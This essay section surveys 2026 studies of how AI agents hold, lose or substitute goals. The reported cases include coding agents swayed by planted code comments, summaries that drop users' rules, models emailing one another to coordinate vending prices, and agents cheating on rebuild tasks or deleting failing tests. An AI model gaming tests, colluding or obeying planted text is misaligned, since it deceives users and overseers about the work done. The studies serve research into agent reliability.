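Pressure to drop a goal can come from the material an agent works on. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and 12 programming requests, and put comments in the code that argued against the rule. One rule told the agent to skip a security check to save time. GPT-5 mini obeyed this rule at first, but by the ninth request was breaking it in every run. Agents seldom drifted the other way, from security towards speed or convenience.

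The agent can't tell who wrote a code comment, so anyone who can edit the code could override a legitimate instruction by inventing a security warning. Still, it seems harsh to count all these violations as failures, since many employers would be glad to have an agent that refused to skip a security check.

### What survives a summary

When a long task fills an agent's context, the model usually writes a summary to replace it. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) tests how this affects an agent's ability to finish the task. It takes successful runs, replaces the record partway through with a summary, and has the agent continue. Claude Opus 5, the best of twelve models, completed 68.5 per cent of the tasks, and the average was 56.7 per cent.

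Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that summarising earlier or later made little difference to the scores of the two models with the largest contexts for which they had useful data. They attribute this to the tasks, which leave the agent's work on disk, where the agent can reread it. Rules are easier to lose than this saved work. In one set of tasks, agents had to rebuild a program without copying the original, going online or wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules, and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

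The same thing happens in real coding sessions. In 44 sessions, summaries lost 6 per cent of the users' requests for features, but 36 per cent of their instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An agent whose summary omits an instruction not to touch the payments code can still deliver the feature, so testing the feature wouldn't reveal the omission. A harness could prevent much of this loss by copying the user's instructions word for word into each new context.

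### Holding a goal for a simulated year

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a much longer test, created by the company Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent handles stock, prices, suppliers and daily fees over many millions of tokens. In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported the newest scores, which come from a version with competing machines. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. These scores aren't comparable with scores from the version without competitors.

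A bank balance is an imperfect measure of whether an agent has kept its goal, because an agent can pursue profit all year and still set bad prices. In the August test, the models could email one another and began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Both actions are consistent with pursuing profit, though an owner might object to price-fixing.

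A mathematical proof is better evidence of sustained pursuit, because one missing step makes it fail. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $x^n + y^n = z^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. According to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. The team clearly held to its goal. It is harder to say how much of that persistence came from the agents, because, unlike those in the trading simulation, they had a person in charge and a proof checker that could reject any faulty step.

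### Repair, replan or abandon

Holding on is a mistake if the plan no longer works. The commitment strategies in the older literature specify when to drop an intention, but an agent with a broken plan can also mend it or make a new one. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, gives each response a value:

$$\begin{aligned}
U_{repair} &= V - \Delta(d) - c_R(d) - \sigma\, \delta_R(d)\, n \\
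U_{replan} &= V - c_P - \sigma\, \delta_P\, n \\
U_{abandon} &= W
\end{aligned}$$

Here $V$ is the value of the best plan still available, $n$ is the number of steps in the current plan, and $d$ is the share of those steps that are broken or depend on a broken step. $\Delta(d)$ is how much worse a repaired plan may be than a fresh one. The effort needed to compute a repair is $c_R(d)$, and the effort needed to compute a new plan is $c_P$. The repair changes an amount $\delta_R(d)$ of the old plan, and the new plan changes $\delta_P$. $\sigma$ is the harm each change does to the people or other agents who were relying on the old plan. $W$ is the value of giving up, for example by handing the problem to a person.

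As damage increases, repairing the plan becomes less attractive, while the values of replanning and abandoning stay the same. The best rule is therefore to repair the plan if the damage is below a threshold, and otherwise to choose the better of the other two options.

Suppose an agent has a 30-step plan for a conference trip. In Tewari's illustrative figures, the best available plan is worth 40 and giving up is worth 30. A new plan costs 3 to compute and makes 24 changes. A repair makes $7.5d$ changes, lowers the plan's value by $8d^{1.5}$ and costs $6d^{1.2}$ to compute. The three responses then have these values:

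| Steps damaged | Price per change, $\sigma$ | Repair | Replan | Abandon | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 34.6 | 37 | 30 | Replan |
| 15 | 0.25 | 33.6 | 31 | 30 | Repair |
| 24 | 0.25 | 28.2 | 31 | 30 | Replan |
| 24 | 0.5 | 26.7 | 25 | 30 | Abandon |

If nobody else depends on the plan, damage to half of it justifies starting again. But if colleagues have booked their own travel around it and each change carries a penalty of 0.25 for disrupting them, the 24 changes in a new plan add up to a penalty of 6, while a repair makes fewer than four changes and adds up to about 1. With that penalty, the threshold for starting again is about 65 per cent damage.

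A broken step puts more of a plan in doubt when later steps depend on it. In a plan of 30 steps that each depend on the one before, a broken step chosen at random puts an average of 15.5 steps in doubt, including itself. If the steps are independent, only the broken step is in doubt. These figures are upper limits, because a broken step can sometimes be replaced without affecting later ones. For example, if a flight is cancelled and its replacement lands at the same time, the rest of the trip is intact.

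Bratman gives two reasons for keeping to a plan: thinking takes effort, and other people rely on the plan. In Tewari's model, only the second reason remains as the effort of planning falls to zero. If that reason is also absent ($\sigma = 0$), an agent should replan after every disturbance, provided a new plan is still worth more than giving up. Language models are reducing the effort of planning, so designers who want a predictable agent may have to penalize it for changing plans.

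The tests so far support the mathematics more than its use in practice. A separate program evaluated the basic model 1.6 million times and found no violations of the claimed results. Tewari also compared the theory with published experiments, including one by Yuan and colleagues on travel agents. In that experiment, replanning beat the main repair method only when several disruptions occurred together and the strongest model did the replanning, which is roughly what the theory predicts. But Tewari didn't fit the model to the data or run any agents. A designer would also need a value for $\sigma$, which the theory doesn't supply.

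### Planning on facts the agent hasn't seen

Tewari's basic model assumes that the agent knows how bad the damage is. Often an agent has to commit with less information. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, had agents fetch a coin from a named room in a nine-room building without telling them how the rooms connect. Conservative agents planned only as far as they had seen. Aggressive agents guessed the missing connections, planned the whole route and replanned when a move failed. Some of the aggressive agents also received accurate statistics, for example that one room lies east of another 86 per cent of the time.

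Every version in this table found the coin. The figures are averages over three models that wrote their own plans:

| Agent | Failed attempts, 2-move routes | Model calls, 2-move routes | Failed attempts, 5–6-move routes | Model calls, 5–6-move routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.02 | 3.1 | 0.07 | 6.6 |
| Aggressive | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 |

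Without the statistics, guessing saved few calls on short routes and caused many more failures. With them, it saved about 40 per cent of the calls. Whether an agent should guess depends on how much harm a failure would do. A wrong click on a website is easy to undo, but a wrong step in a laboratory procedure may ruin the sample. Huang and colleagues also found that models which translated the problem into a formal description treated likely connections almost as facts. This could be dangerous if the statistics were wrong, but the experiment didn't test that.

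### When the user changes the goal

An agent may also have to drop only part of what it is doing. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has searched for hotels, filtered the results by location and then filtered them by rating. If the user adds "also check the reviews", all three results remain valid. If the user says "I'd rather be near the airport", the results of both filters are out of date, because the rating filter used the list of hotels in the old location.

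A model that judges each step separately can miss this, because nothing about the rating requirement has changed. Chowdhury instead asks the model once what kind of change the user has made, and ordinary software finds the results that depend on it. On artificial tasks, GPT-4o achieved 28 per cent of the possible savings when it judged step by step, and it reused 30 outdated results. It achieved all the savings and reused no outdated results when it was asked the single question. This method is a small version of the belief revision function that the basic language-model loop lacks. It works only if the harness has recorded what each result depends on, and the models that made these judgments are old.

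In a further test, GPT-5 agents that kept their completed work and full message history passed 11 per cent of tasks, the same as agents that started again. When Chowdhury kept the work but replaced the history with a short record of what was done and what remained, the pass rate rose to 52 per cent. The old messages may have biased the agents towards the old goal, as in the trading simulation. If so, a short record can help an agent switch goals, provided the record includes the rules that summaries tend to omit.

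### Recognising that a goal is impossible

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, checked every action against a hidden formal model of the task, which determined whether the action was possible, whether the agent had reached its goal and whether any plan could reach it. The best system solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan in advance, but only 40 per cent when it acted step by step. The environment doesn't explain the difference, because an agent acting step by step could have written the whole plan first and then followed it.

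The agents checked the current state before only 7 per cent of their actions, and most failed runs ended with an action that was impossible at that point. The test was strict, since a single impossible action ended the run.

Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, such as one that required a delivery in a city with no truck. The systems recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9 per cent, and they wrongly declared a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts. A single-minded agent is supposed to give up when it believes its goal is impossible, but that rule doesn't help if the agent never forms the belief. All four models came from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families and didn't use extended reasoning, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The method would work just as well on newer models.

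### Pursuing a substitute

An agent can persist at an easier goal than the one its user wanted. In the program-rebuilding tasks that Salle and colleagues used, an agent could avoid most of the work by copying or wrapping the original program. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview cheated in most of its runs, even though the researchers had chosen these tasks partly because cheating was less common on them than on others. They used only a few tasks, so we can't infer from this result how often the model would cheat in ordinary work.

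Agents began to cheat before the first summary, when the rules were still in their context, so forgetting the rules doesn't explain how the cheating started. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even cause the forgetting, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary.

These results show that the phrase "acts autonomously to meet its design objectives" is ambiguous. A coding agent that deletes a failing test has met its objective if the objective is for all the tests to pass, but if the objective is a working calendar program, the agent has acted autonomously towards something else. Similarly, in CoinRun, reaching the end of the level no longer meant getting the coin once the coin was moved.

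Kenton and colleagues' idea of changing the effects of actions suggests a way to find out which goal a coding agent has. A developer could make a deleted test count as a failure and tell the agent so. If the agent then stops deleting tests and repairs the program, it was probably aiming at the test score.

The definition seems best read as describing what an agent is for, without implying that the agent reliably does it. A faulty thermostat is still a thermostat, and a model that cheats in most runs still senses, acts and pursues a goal without help. On this reading, however, users cannot tell from the word "agent" whether a system will pursue the objective they gave it. To find out, they need to see how it behaves when a shortcut is available.
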